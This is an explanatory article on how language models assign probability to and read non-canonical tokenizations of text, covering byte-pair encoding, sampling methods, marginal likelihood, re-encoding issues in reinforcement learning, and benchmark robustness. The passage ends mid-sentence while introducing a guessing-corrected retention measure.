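# How language models handle non-canonical tokenizations of familiar text

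## What a tokenization is and how many a text has

A tokenization is a way of writing a text as a sequence of tokens, which are the items in a language model's fixed vocabulary. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a group of digits. Each model comes with a tokenizer, a program that turns text into tokens by fixed rules, so it always splits the same text the same way. The resulting sequence is the text's canonical tokenization.

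The vocabulary nearly always allows other tokenizations of the same text. If it contains "cat", "ca", "at" and the three single letters, an experimenter can also give the model the word as "ca" + "t", "c" + "at" or "c" + "a" + "t". These tokenizations are called non-canonical, and ordinary training text contains almost none of them. Models often still respond sensibly to them. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) re-split the questions of 20 benchmarks at random, and the best of their three models kept 93.4% of its usual score.

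### From text to probabilities

Every token in the vocabulary has a number. The tokenizer turns a text into a list of these numbers, and the model uses each one to look up a vector, a long row of learned values that the rest of the network computes with. The numbers are arbitrary, so if "cat" is 9,000 and "at" is 300, the numbers don't show that the strings share two letters.

At each position, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. As a single token, "cat" has probability p(cat). Split into "c" and "at", it has probability p(c) × p(at | c), where p(at | c) is the probability of "at" given that "c" came before. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stress in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that a model therefore assigns probabilities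 to token sequences, and that two sequences spelling the same string can get different probabilities.

Developers could give each text only one tokenization by feeding the model one character at a time. But according to *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), modern models work on larger pieces because single characters produce long sequences. The computation needed for attention, the operation by which a transformer relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the number of tokens, so twice as many tokens need four times as much computation. Whole words would make sequences shorter, but a finite list of words can't include all the new ones people keep writing. Pieces of words can spell anything and still keep sequences manageable.

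A model normally keeps the same tokenizer throughout training. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it is given. Further training on instructions paired with good responses produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind a chat assistant. The two kinds of model behave very differently on non-canonical input.

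### How byte-pair encoding picks one tokenization

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words for translation systems. BPE has a learning phase, which runs once, and an encoding phase, which runs on each new text.

The learning phase can be shown with a corpus of eleven words, in which "cat" appears five times, "at" four times and "ca" (short for *circa*) twice.

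1. Split every word into characters. The vocabulary starts as c, a, t.
2. Count the adjacent pairs. The pair a–t occurs nine times and c–a seven times. Merge the more frequent pair into a new token, "at".
3. Count again in the rewritten corpus. The five cats now read c–at, so that pair occurs five times, while c–a survives only in the two copies of "ca". Merge c–at into "cat".
4. One pair is left, c–a, with two occurrences. Merge it into "ca".

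The vocabulary is now {c, a, t, ca, at, cat}, and the tokenizer stores the three merges in the order it learned them: a+t, then c+at, then c+a. The number of merges is the only setting the designer has to choose. Sennrich and colleagues used 59,500 merges in one of their German vocabularies. This example starts from letters, but tokenizers like those Zheng and colleagues study start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. The difference hardly matters for plain English, since each letter is one byte.

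To encode a text, the tokenizer splits it into characters, then repeatedly applies the earliest-learned merge that fits until none does. For example, "cat" starts as c–a–t, becomes c–at, and then cat, so its canonical tokenization is [cat]. The merge c+a is never applied, because the tokenizer learned a+t earlier and that merge uses up the "a".

The same procedure handles words that were not in the corpus. In an example from Sennrich and colleagues, merges learned from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" turn the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er". Here the split matches the parts of the word, but it need not, because BPE merges depend only on frequency. Bauwens, Kaczér and de Lhoneux (2025), in *GRaMPa*, report that the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2 splits "horseshoe" into "horses" and "hoe".

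### Counting the alternatives

With the six-token vocabulary, "cat" has four tokenizations: [cat], [ca, t], [c, at] and [c, a, t]. Listing them by hand soon becomes unreliable for longer words, but a short recurrence can count them.

Number the positions in the word from 0, before the "c", to 3, after the "t". Let W(i) be the number of ways to finish the word from position i. At the end there is nothing left to do, which counts as one way, so W(3) = 1. For any earlier position,

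W(i) = the sum of W(j) over every later position j such that the characters from i to j form a token.

Working backwards:

- W(2) = W(3) = 1, since only "t" fits.
- W(1) = W(2) + W(3) = 2, by way of "a" or "at".
- W(0) = W(1) + W(2) + W(3) = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, by way of "c", "ca" or "cat".

In a diagram of this, the four positions are dots in a row, and each token that fits is an arrow from its start position to its end position. "Cat" has six arrows. A tokenization is a path along the arrows from the first dot to the last, and W(i) is the number of paths from dot i to the last dot.

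A word of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap is either cut or not, so the word has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations. "Cat" has the maximum of four because every stretch of it is a token. Real vocabularies don't contain every string, so a word can have fewer. Bauwens and colleagues count 16 tokenizations out of a possible 32 for the string "GRAMPA" with a small vocabulary. Geh and colleagues find 52 for the word "Tokens" in the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The maximum there is 64, counting the space before the word as a character.

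Over a longer text these numbers multiply. A hundred words with four tokenizations each together have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, even if no token spans two words. Geh and colleagues put the number for the abstract of their paper at more than 10²⁶⁷. Counting the tokenizations takes little computation, because the paths share arrows and the work grows only with the number of arrows. But there are too many to go through one by one, so experiments on non-canonical input have to pick a few.

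### Picking one at random

Building a tokenization from left to right, with an equal chance of choosing each token that fits, does not make every tokenization equally likely. For "cat", the first token is "c", "ca" or "cat", each with probability one third. Only "t" can follow "ca", so [ca, t] and [cat] each come up a third of the time, while [c, at] and [c, a, t] each come up a sixth of the time.

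Zheng and colleagues correct this by choosing each piece in proportion to the number of ways to finish the word after it. At the start of "cat", "c" leads to W(1) = 2 completions, "ca" to one and "cat" to one, so their chances are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. After "c", the pieces "a" and "at" have one completion each, so each has a chance of 1/2. Each of the four tokenizations therefore has a chance of 1/4. The general proof works backwards from the end of the word. A step from i to j has probability W(j)/W(i). If each completion from j has probability 1/W(j), multiplying the two gives every completion from i a probability of 1/W(i), whichever piece came first.

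*Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization* (Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki, 2024) reaches the same result less directly. Its sampler, as Bauwens and colleagues describe it, takes the unweighted walk and then discards some of the results. For "cat", it would discard half of the draws of [cat] and half of the draws of [ca, t], which makes the four tokenizations equally likely.

Uniform samplers can differ in which set of tokenizations they draw from. Zheng and colleagues apply their procedure to each canonical token separately, so their random tokenizations only subdivide those tokens. Llama 2's canonical tokenization of "Tokens" is [Tok, ens], which their method could split into [Tok, en, s] but never [To, ken, s], because "ken" crosses the boundary between "Tok" and "ens". Their pseudocode also counts the uncut token as an option, so "cat" on its own would stay whole a quarter of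 the time, though a long passage is almost certain to have at least one token split. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a sampler that draws from the tokenizations of the entire string and can cross such boundaries.

They also criticise a simpler recipe, StochasTok, which splits a token into two smaller tokens, may then split one of those, and so on. It produces some tokenizations more often than others with the same number of splits, and it can't produce some at all. For example, if the vocabulary has "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can't split "revolution" into [re, vol, ution], because the first split would need one of the missing tokens.

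Even a tokenization drawn uniformly from all the possible ones typically consists of small pieces, because there are many more ways to cut a word into small pieces than into large ones. It therefore comes fairly close to spelling the text out. Bauwens and colleagues show that if every possible string were a token, single characters would turn up about twice as often as two-character pieces, and those about twice as often as three-character pieces.

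### Character-level tokenization and BPE-dropout

In the character-level tokenization, each character is its own token, so producing it involves no random choice. *Subword Regularization* (2018), which introduced the practice of sampling several tokenizations during training, points out that this tokenization is always available if the vocabulary contains all the individual characters. It is the finest tokenization possible for English text. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so a byte-based vocabulary can split Chinese text further.

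*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) introduced a method that randomly skips merges to vary the training text of translation systems. At each encoding step, the tokenizer drops each merge that could apply with probability p, then carries out the highest-ranking merge left. It stops when none is left. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary BPE, while p = 1 prevents all merges and leaves the text as characters.

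For "cat" with p = 0.1, two merges are possible at first, a+t and c+a, and a+t has priority. It is kept with probability 0.9. The merge c+at is then also kept with probability 0.9, so the result is [cat] 81% of the time and [c, at] 9% of the time. If a+t is dropped and c+a is kept, which happens 9% of the time, the result is [ca, t], because no merge joins ca and t. Both are dropped in the remaining 1% of cases, which leaves the three letters separate.

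| Tokenization of "cat" | Length ratio | Uniform sampling | Character-level | BPE-dropout, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [cat] (canonical) | 1 | 25% | 0% | 81% |
| [ca, t] | 2 | 25% | 0% | 9% |
| [c, at] | 2 | 25% | 0% | 9% |
| [c, a, t] | 3 | 0.25 × 100 = 25% | 100% | 1% |

The length ratio is the number of tokens in a tokenization divided by the number in the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues use it to measure how finely a text is split, varying p from 0.1 to 0.9 in BPE-dropout to get a range of ratios. Steger and colleagues instead report splits per canonical token. Each split adds one token, so three splits per token correspond to a length ratio of 4. Provilkov and colleagues report that p = 0.1 makes text in European languages about 1.25 times longer on average, while Chinese and Japanese needed p = 0.6 for the same effect.

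At low p, the method mostly returns the canonical form. Cognetta and colleagues ran it on the word "tokenization" with p = 0.1, and 97.77% of the draws were the canonical [to, ken, ization]. This happens because a merge dropped at one step becomes available again at the next and is usually applied before the word is finished. Two studies can therefore both report results on "random tokenizations" even though one barely changed the tokenization and the other split most words into single letters and pairs of letters.

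### What changes and what stays the same

None of these methods alters the string. The tokens [c, a, t] still join to form "cat". A typo such as "caat" is a different string with its own canonical tokenization. So is "c a t" with typed spaces, which has five characters. Many tokenizers attach a space to the letter after it, so "a" with a space in front is a separate vocabulary item from plain "a", with its own number and vector. Zheng and colleagues contrast the misspelling "farme" in its canonical tokens with the correctly spelled "farmer" fed in letter by letter. Users can't normally produce a non-canonical tokenization by typing, because their text goes through the tokenizer first, so the experimenter has to give the model the token numbers directly.

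Zheng and colleagues describe their non-canonical tokenizations as "entirely unseen during training", which is a fair description of the token sequences. BPE merges do not cross the spaces between words, so a given word is tokenized the same way each time, and a model with [cat] as its canonical form would not have received [c, at] for that word. However, some developers train on varied tokenizations on purpose, and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, was trained with some of its multi-character punctuation tokens split at random.

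The model has usually seen the individual tokens many times in other contexts. "At" is a word, and fragments like "ution" or "ken" are in the vocabulary because they were frequent at some stage of the merging. But Sennrich and colleagues noticed that their vocabulary contained "safeguar", a by-product of building "safeguard", and that every occurrence of it in the training text had been merged into the longer token. A network gets no practice reading a token like that. The same is true of the single letters c, a and t in the eleven-word corpus above, though single letters are common enough in real text, for instance in initials and rare names. For most non-canonical input, then, the model receives familiar tokens in an order it has not seen for that word.

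## How much probability models give to alternative tokenizations

A model that saw "cat" only as [cat] in training still gives [c, at] some probability. The probability of a tokenization is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a string's marginal probability is the sum of the probabilities of every tokenization that spells it. Suppose a model gives [cat] a probability of 0.30, [ca, t] 0.005, [c, at] 0.004 and [c, a, t] 0.0012. The marginal probability of "cat" is then 0.3102. The canonical share is the fraction of the marginal probability that belongs to the canonical tokenization, which here is 0.30/0.3102, or about 97%.

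Almost everyone who scores text with a language model computes p(T) only for the canonical tokenization, assuming that all other tokenizations together have negligible probability.

The rest is never exactly zero, because of the formula that produces the probabilities. The last layer of the network gives each vocabulary item i a score zᵢ, and a function called the softmax converts the scores:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

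The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token, and therefore every sequence, gets a positive probability. Training can greatly lower the score of an unwanted token, but not to minus infinity. Even gibberish gets a positive probability, and so does every sequence under an untrained network, which spreads probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary. A positive probability for [c, at] is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about it. Finding such evidence requires knowing how much probability there is and how it is distributed.

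### Estimating the sum

The recurrence that counts tokenizations can't add up their probabilities. It works for counting because the number of ways to finish "cat" after "ca" is the same whether the path so far is [ca] or [c, a]. A language model's predictions depend on the preceding tokens, so the probability of "t" after [ca] differs from its probability after [c, a], and every path needs its own calculation. Geh and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can compute the sum exactly in general. Researchers can score every tokenization of a short word, but they estimate the sum for anything longer.

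Geh and colleagues use the usual estimation method, importance sampling with one-step look-ahead. At each step as the model generates, the sampler discards every token that doesn't match the next part of the target string, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This guarantees that the output spells the string, but it also makes the sampler draw each tokenization more often than the model would produce it. The method therefore records p(T)/q(T) for each draw, where p(T) is the probability that the model produces tokenization T and q(T) is the probability that the sampler draws it.

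In the "cat" example, suppose the model's first-step probabilities are 0.30 for "cat", 0.01 for "ca" and 0.04 for "c". The other 0.65 is on tokens that can't start the word. The sampler divides each of the three probabilities by their sum, 0.35, so it picks "cat" 86% of the time. After "ca", the model gives "t" a probability of 0.5, but the sampler always picks it. After "c", the model gives "at" 0.10 and "a" 0.15, and after [c, a] it gives "t" 0.2.

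| Tokenization | Model's probability p | Chance of a draw q | Recorded value p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| [cat] | 0.3000 | 85.7% | 0.3500 |
| [ca, t] | 0.0050 | 2.9% | 0.1750 |
| [c, at] | 0.0040 | 4.6% | 0.0875 |
| [c, a, t] | 0.0012 | 6.9% | 0.0175 |

Weighting each recorded value by its chance of being drawn and adding the results gives 0.3102 again, so the method is right on average. But no single draw gives that value, and the sampler draws [c, a, t] more often than [ca, t] even though the model gives [c, a, t] less probability. This happens because the sampler looks only one step ahead. It checks that "c" fits the string, but not how much probability the model gives the rest of the word after it.

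On longer strings this becomes a real problem. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, drew 1,000 different tokenizations of each test string and ranked them by the model's probability and by the sampler's. The average rank correlations were between 0.58 and 0.80, where 1 would mean identical order. They also computed a second estimate by adding up the model's probabilities for every tokenization that splits one canonical token in two, plus some randomly chosen short tokenizations, counting each once. Because this sum covers only some of the tokenizations, it can't exceed the true total. With the canonical tokenization left out of both estimates, importance sampling gave a lower value than this partial sum in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. An estimate can usually be too low and still be right on average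 if rare draws with very large values make up the difference.

Pohl and colleagues observed that a very large share of the non-canonical probability belongs to tokenizations that are almost canonical, such as those with a single token split in two. This is why the rival method works. A uniformly random tokenization consists mostly of small fragments, so it would almost never be one of these near-canonical ones.

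### Common words and strange ones

Geh and colleagues studied three models: Llama2-7B, Google's Gemma-2B and Mamba-130M, a small non-transformer model. Of the 52 tokenizations of "Tokens", the canonical one has 0.996 of the probability, and the other 51 share the remaining 0.004.

In two of the paper's other examples, an alternative tokenization gets more probability than the canonical one. For "tongueless", the canonical tokenization gets 0.474 and the split into "tongue" and "less" gets 0.518. For "Hypnopaturist", which is not a dictionary word, the canonical tokenization gets 0.0004 and a single alternative gets 0.9948.

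A plausible explanation is that the model saw the canonical split of "Tokens" many times in training but never saw that of "Hypnopaturist". It has to predict how the tokenizer would split a new word, which isn't easy because the split depends on the order of the tokenizer's merges. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, splits "Thing" (with no space in front) into "T" and "hing", even though its vocabulary includes "Th" and "ing".

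The smallest GPT-2 model rarely gives much probability to alternative tokenizations, according to *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski et al., 2023). The paper's sampler looks more than one token ahead by dividing the text into blocks, roughly words, scoring up to 128 tokenizations of each block and drawing one in proportion to its probability. On Wikipedia articles, the canonical tokenization had more than 0.999 of the probability in 90% of blocks. It had less than half in 0.7% of blocks, including "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine".

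### What a gap of half a percent means

Cao and Rimell (2021) made the first estimates for whole documents in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*. They trained English and German models on news text with a unigram tokenizer, which gives each token a fixed score and picks the split with the best total. These scores also define a distribution from which to sample alternatives. They took 128 tokenizations of each document and compared perplexities. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each word. A value of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely words.

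On the news text the models had trained on, the marginal made almost no difference (16.47 against 16.49 in English). The largest improvement was 1.9%, on abstracts of scientific papers, and on German web text it was 0.9%. The single best tokenization in the sample accounted for most of the improvement. That is more consistent with cases like "Hypnopaturist", where one alternative has nearly all the probability, than with thousands of alternatives each adding a little.

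Chirkova and colleagues report their results in bits per character, the average of −log₂ p over the characters of a text. Lower values mean better prediction. Using the marginal probability, which sums over all tokenizations of the text, usually lowered the figure by less than 0.5%, but by up to 2% on transcribed speeches. They conclude that ignoring the other tokenizations is mostly harmless.

The percentages in the two studies are not in the same units. Cao and Rimell's 1.9% drop in perplexity, from 179.20 to 175.87, is a reduction of about 0.027 bits per word. GPT-2's 0.45% on Wikipedia is 0.0050 bits per character, or about 0.03 bits per word at six characters a word. The two effects are therefore nearly the same size, even though the first percentage is about four times the second.

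Both also make the share of probability on alternative tokenizations look smaller than it is. Bits are logarithms, so a saving of k bits means that the marginal probability is 2ᵏ times the canonical probability. The last column shows the canonical tokenization's share for 1,000 characters of text, calculated from the gaps that Chirkova and colleagues measured.

| Model and text | Relative gap | Bits saved per 1,000 characters | Implied canonical share |
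|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, French | 0.10% | 0.8 | 57% |
| GPT-2, news | 0.30% | 2.8 | 14% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.45% | 5.0 | 3% |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.98% | 5.9 | 2% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.31% | 16.3 | 1 in 80,000 |
| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 1.99% | 20.4 | 1 in 1.4 million |

(BLOOM is an open multilingual model; the version here has 1.7 billion parameters.)

So the canonical tokenization's log-probability can be very close to the marginal log-probability even when it holds only a small share of the marginal probability. GPT-2 needs about 1,108 bits to encode a thousand characters of Wikipedia, so saving 5 bits hardly changes the total, but it is a factor of 32 in probability. The shares are averages on a logarithmic scale, and the canonical share would be much higher than 3% for a passage without rare words. Both models are also small and old, and the gap could well be different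 for a current model.

### Why long outputs are often non-canonical

Geh and colleagues also let the models generate text freely and found that longer samples were less likely to be canonical from beginning to end. Even a canonical share as high as the 0.996 for "Tokens" would produce this decline, because each additional word is another chance for a non-canonical tokenization. If every word had that share and the words were independent, the chance that 100 words in a row were all canonical would be 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 0.67. For 500 words it would be about 0.13.

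A model that samples freely produces a string s with its marginal probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all tokenizations of s. Given that the model has produced s, the probability that the tokens are canonical is the canonical share of s, the fraction of that sum contributed by the canonical tokenization. The expected proportion of canonical outputs therefore exactly equals the average canonical share over texts the model generates.

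Treating deviations as independent is only a convenience here. Cao and Rimell found that a repeated word is much harder for a model to predict when its tokenization changes. A model that has written a variable name in a non-canonical way will therefore tend to repeat that tokenization, so deviations will cluster. For the same number of deviations, clustering leaves more outputs entirely canonical than independence would.

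The kind of text also matters. Geh and colleagues report that most of the non-canonical outputs were code or text in languages other than English, so the fall with length is weaker evidence about ordinary English prose. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) uses German output as its test case and examines how a provider that charges by the token can charge two different prices for the same text.

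Vieira and colleagues estimate Z, the probability that a model's whole output is canonical. They regard the probability on other tokenizations as a mistake, since the training data never contains them, and they propose to remove it. One way is to keep only canonical outputs and divide their probabilities by Z so that they add up to 1 again. The log-probability of every canonical sequence then rises by −log₂ Z bits. This gain can't be negative, and it is large only if the model often produces non-canonical outputs.

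They measured the gain on text set aside for testing. Llama 3.1 8B needed 161.5 bits for an average string from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of mostly newspaper text, and 160.1 after the correction. The difference of 1.4 bits implies that Z is about 0.38. By the same arithmetic, Z is about 0.35 for the 1B Llama model and 0.55 for the 3B one, and between 0.25 and 0.45 for three sizes of GPT-2 with outputs capped at 1,024 tokens. So for most of these models, more than half of freely sampled outputs contain at least one non-canonical stretch. Z doesn't seem to rise consistently with model size, at least in this range. These estimates are rough because they come from 2,000 samples per model and a canonicality test that is occasionally wrong.

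Generating from the corrected distribution is slow if Z is small, because the simple method throws away each non-canonical output and starts again. A faster method blocks any token that would make the sequence non-canonical at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This somewhat distorts the relative probabilities of canonical texts. On the Penn Treebank it left Llama 3.1 8B at 161.5 bits, but on a set of Wikipedia articles it reduced the total from 248.2 bits to 245.8, while the exact correction reduced it only to 246.8. Vieira and colleagues also fine-tuned two GPT-2 models with the blocking in place, and these did at most 0.3 bits better than models fine-tuned without it. All of these gains are below 2%, and the experiments measured only the fit to existing text, so it is unknown whether readers would notice any improvement in the models' output.

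The strangest case is a short Wikipedia passage about the English actor Robert Boulter. GPT-2 gives its canonical tokenization only 2.7% of the probability, less than it gives each of at least three alternatives. The passage uses ordinary words, and the alternatives differ in things like how they group line breaks and whether they attach a space to the "@" signs that this dataset puts around hyphens. Odd formatting, and not only rare words, can therefore shift probability to non-canonical tokenizations, and it may well be part of why code does badly.

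### Decoding the output and encoding it again

Non-canonical tokens make no difference to a person reading the output, because the text is the same, but they matter when a program turns the text back into tokens, since a tokenizer always returns the canonical ones. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the vLLM project, which develops a widely used program for running language models, gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING". Decoding those tokens and encoding the text again produces "HAV" and "ING".

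This happens regularly in reinforcement learning, where a model produces an answer, a program scores it, and the trainer raises or lowers the probability of the answer's tokens. If the trainer receives the answer as text and encodes it again, it adjusts the probability of "HAV" and "ING", which the model never chose. The problem is especially likely with models that work as agents, calling tools over many turns, because most agent software communicates with the model through an interface that used to return only text. vLLM added an option to return the token numbers as well.

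Other developers have reached the same solution. *ProRL Agent* (2026) keeps the sampled token IDs throughout training and tokenizes only new material, such as tool output. *Polar* (2026) copies the generated tokens directly from the program that ran the model, which lets it train agents inside existing software. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* gives the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded".

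It is less clear how much damage re-encoding does by itself. vLLM says only that it "possibly" leads to unstable training. In an informal report, He and Xie trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. When the original tokens were not preserved, training collapsed before step 50. But converting tokens to text and back can change the string as well as the token boundaries. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that software that parses a tool call and writes it out again may alter spaces or repair broken syntax. A collapse under those conditions can't be attributed to non-canonical tokenization.

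*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) studies the case where the text stays the same and only the tokens change. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer to a sum.) It compares matched pairs of training runs. In some pairs the run with re-encoded tokens finished ahead, which is evidence against the idea that re-encoding reliably ruins training. The paper also shows, for a simplified model, that reweighting the update can't repair the mismatch. Reweighting is the standard fix when two programs assign different probabilities to the same token sequence, but re-encoding produces a second sequence. Keeping the original tokens takes little extra work, so developers have good reason to do it even if the harm is usually small.

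### Whether the extra probability carries information

Non-canonical tokenizations might be useful even when they hold very little probability. In a multiple-choice test, a model can score each answer by its probability and choose the highest. If the non-canonical probability of the right answer is a thousandth of a percent and that of each wrong answer is even smaller, the right answer still ranks first.

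Geh and colleagues tested this by adding up the probabilities of sampled non-canonical tokenizations of each answer. They report mean accuracy gains of 1.49, 0.69 and 2.23 percentage points over canonical scoring, which they describe as significant signal. Accuracy fell in one combination of model and benchmark, Mamba on HellaSwag, which covers everyday situations.

The gains are small given that Geh and colleagues tested on subsets of 1,000 questions. If two scoring methods differ in correctness on 100 of those questions, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so a gain of 0.69 on one benchmark could easily be chance. Averages over several benchmarks vary less, and the gain of 2.23 is harder to dismiss.

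The number of samples is a more serious difficulty. Geh and colleagues chose it for each case on held-out data, which is fair, but if the full sum were simply the better score, more samples should always help and no tuning would be needed. Mamba's largest gain came with a single sample. One sample gives a very poor estimate of a sum over thousands of tokenizations, so the gain probably didn't come from a more accurate marginal probability.

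Pohl and colleagues repeated the comparison with two Llama 2 models and three Gemma 3 models, on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. They scored answers either by the probability of the canonical tokenization alone or by the total probability of the non-canonical ones, which they estimated with importance sampling and with a method of their own. Canonical scoring was best in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, often by a wide margin. On the ARC science questions, Gemma 3 27B got 93.4% right with canonical scoring, 81.1% with Pohl and colleagues' method, and 52.8% with importance sampling.

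The main exception was MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, on which both Llama 2 models improved. The larger model went from 36.6% to 40.7% with importance sampling, a difference of about ten questions. The smaller model scored 29.0% with canonical tokens, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The other exception was the smallest Gemma 3 model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where only one of the two estimates beat canonical scoring.

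Pohl and colleagues take their results as evidence that non-canonical tokenizations carry a useful signal. The 81.1% result supports this, since it is far above chance and a model that attached no meaning to non-canonical tokens could not reach it. But the signal is mostly a noisier form of the information already in the canonical score. The evidence that other tokenizations add something new is a gain of a few points in some models but not others. The translation test doesn't strengthen that evidence. Gemma 3 produced four translations of each sentence, and the researchers used each score to select one, but no score was consistently better.

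### Which number is the real probability

Cao and Rimell argue that a language model should be judged by the marginal probability of a text, summed over all its tokenizations, because a score based on one tokenization depends on the quality of the tokenizer as well as the model. Vieira and colleagues treat the probability given to non-canonical tokenizations as an error to remove. Both can be right, because the first argument is about how to evaluate a model and the second is about how to correct it.

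A string's marginal probability, summed over all its tokenizations, is how often a model will write that string when it samples freely. The canonical tokenization's probability is a lower bound on the marginal, and added up over all possible strings it comes to Z, not 1. Dividing by Z makes the total 1, but the result describes a different system that discards its non-canonical outputs. Many deployed systems differ from both because they drop improbable tokens at each step before sampling, which sets the probability of some tokenizations to zero and also changes the marginal.

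The choice between the marginal and the correction by Vieira and colleagues is less obvious when measuring how well a model fits text. The marginal adds the probability of a string's other tokenizations to that string, while the correction pools all the non-canonical probability and divides it among strings proportionally. For GPT-2 small, the two gains are similar. The gap of 0.0050 bits per character on Wikipedia would be about 1.5 bits for a Wikipedia string of the average length in Vieira and colleagues' test, where their correction gains 1.9 bits.

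Training raised the probability of canonical token sequences but did not optimise the marginal, which sums over all tokenizations of a string. The probabilities of the other tokenizations are a by-product of how the network generalises, so the marginal should not be read as the model's true estimate for the string, independent of the tokenizer. These probabilities also don't measure how well a model can interpret a tokenization. A model may be very unlikely to write "cat" as three separate letters and still interpret them correctly in its input, as Zheng and colleagues found for instruction-tuned models.

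## How well instruction-tuned models read re-tokenized English

Zheng and colleagues tested whether instruction-tuned models understand re-tokenized text by running 20 English benchmarks on three open models: Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B. Each model received the questions in canonical, random and character-level tokenizations, without extra training to prepare for them.

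The random tokenizations already consist mostly of small pieces, because the sampler chooses uniformly among all the ways of subdividing each canonical token. At character level, a 300-character question becomes 300 tokens instead of roughly 70, and the model receives almost none of the vectors it normally gets for whole words.

Zheng and colleagues show Llama's answers to one prompt under each of the three tokenizations, and the answers are very similar. The models also generally write their answers in canonical tokens, even when the prompt is tokenized letter by letter.

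*weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains why it is surprising that models can read re-tokenized English. If only one word were split into fragments, a model could infer it from the neighbouring words. When the neighbours are fragmented too, the model has to recover at least some words from their pieces alone before context can help with the rest.

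### Scores on the 20 benchmarks

On average, Qwen kept 93.4% of its canonical score with random tokenization and 90.8% with character-level tokenization. Llama kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 73.1% and 62.0%.

The results behind these averages vary widely by benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the benchmarks under canonical, random and character-level tokenization, in that order. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. In Winograd, the model must decide which of two things a pronoun refers to. GSM8K contains school math word problems, and DROP contains questions that require combining facts from a passage.

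| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 86.4 / 84.6 / 83.8 | 76.2 / 62.1 / 53.8 | 77.0 / 39.6 / 32.4 |
| MMLU | 25 | 71.7 / 68.0 / 64.4 | 68.2 / 56.6 / 44.2 | 59.5 / 43.2 / 30.4 |
| Winograd | 50 | 72.4 / 55.6 / 45.8 | 74.4 / 65.0 / 61.4 | 72.4 / 63.8 / 53.4 |
| GSM8K | about 0 | 87.3 / 81.2 / 78.8 | 82.0 / 70.3 / 66.0 | 73.9 / 50.8 / 38.1 |
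| DROP | about 0 | 88.2 / 87.4 / 88.2 | 88.8 / 88.2 / 83.8 | 77.0 / 71.4 / 69.4 |

On ARC-Challenge, Qwen loses less than three points even when it gets the question as single letters, while OLMo loses more than half its score. Scores on DROP hardly fall. The passage that comes with each DROP question gives the model several chances to pick up the relevant facts, but it probably doesn't explain this by itself, because Llama loses 19.2 points with random tokenization on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that also come with a passage containing the answer.

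Winograd is the one benchmark where Qwen, the most robust model overall, does worst. A typical Winograd question says that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and asks what "it" refers to. The answer changes if "big" becomes "small", so misreading one short word is enough to get the question wrong. This can't fully explain Qwen's result, because Llama and OLMo face the same difficulty and their scores drop less.

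Another benchmark, AlpacaEval, uses open-ended requests that have no single right answer. A language model judges the answer to the re-tokenized prompt against the answer to the canonical one, and a score of 50% means the two are equally good. With prompts split into individual characters, Qwen scored 48.2% and OLMo 38.7%, so the judge rated Qwen's answers nearly as good as usual.

Small differences on single benchmarks are weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues sampled 500 MMLU questions, and a score near 80% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Llama scored 2 points higher on Winogrande with random tokenization than with canonical tokenization. If the Winogrande sample was of similar size, the gain could easily be due to chance.

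### Correcting for guesses

Zheng and colleagues describe these models as "surprisingly robust", but Steger and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that language models are "surprisingly brittle". The disagreement is partly about which model to look at, but how the loss is measured also matters.

Retention is the score under a non-canonical tokenization divided by the canonical score:

retention = 100 × s / c,

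where s is the new score and c the canonical one. The averages above are plain means of this ratio over the 20 benchmarks. The trouble is that a model that understood nothing could still get 25% on a test with four options. With a canonical score of 77%, its retention would be 32%, even though it had lost everything.

A fairer measure subtracts the guessing score g from both numbers:

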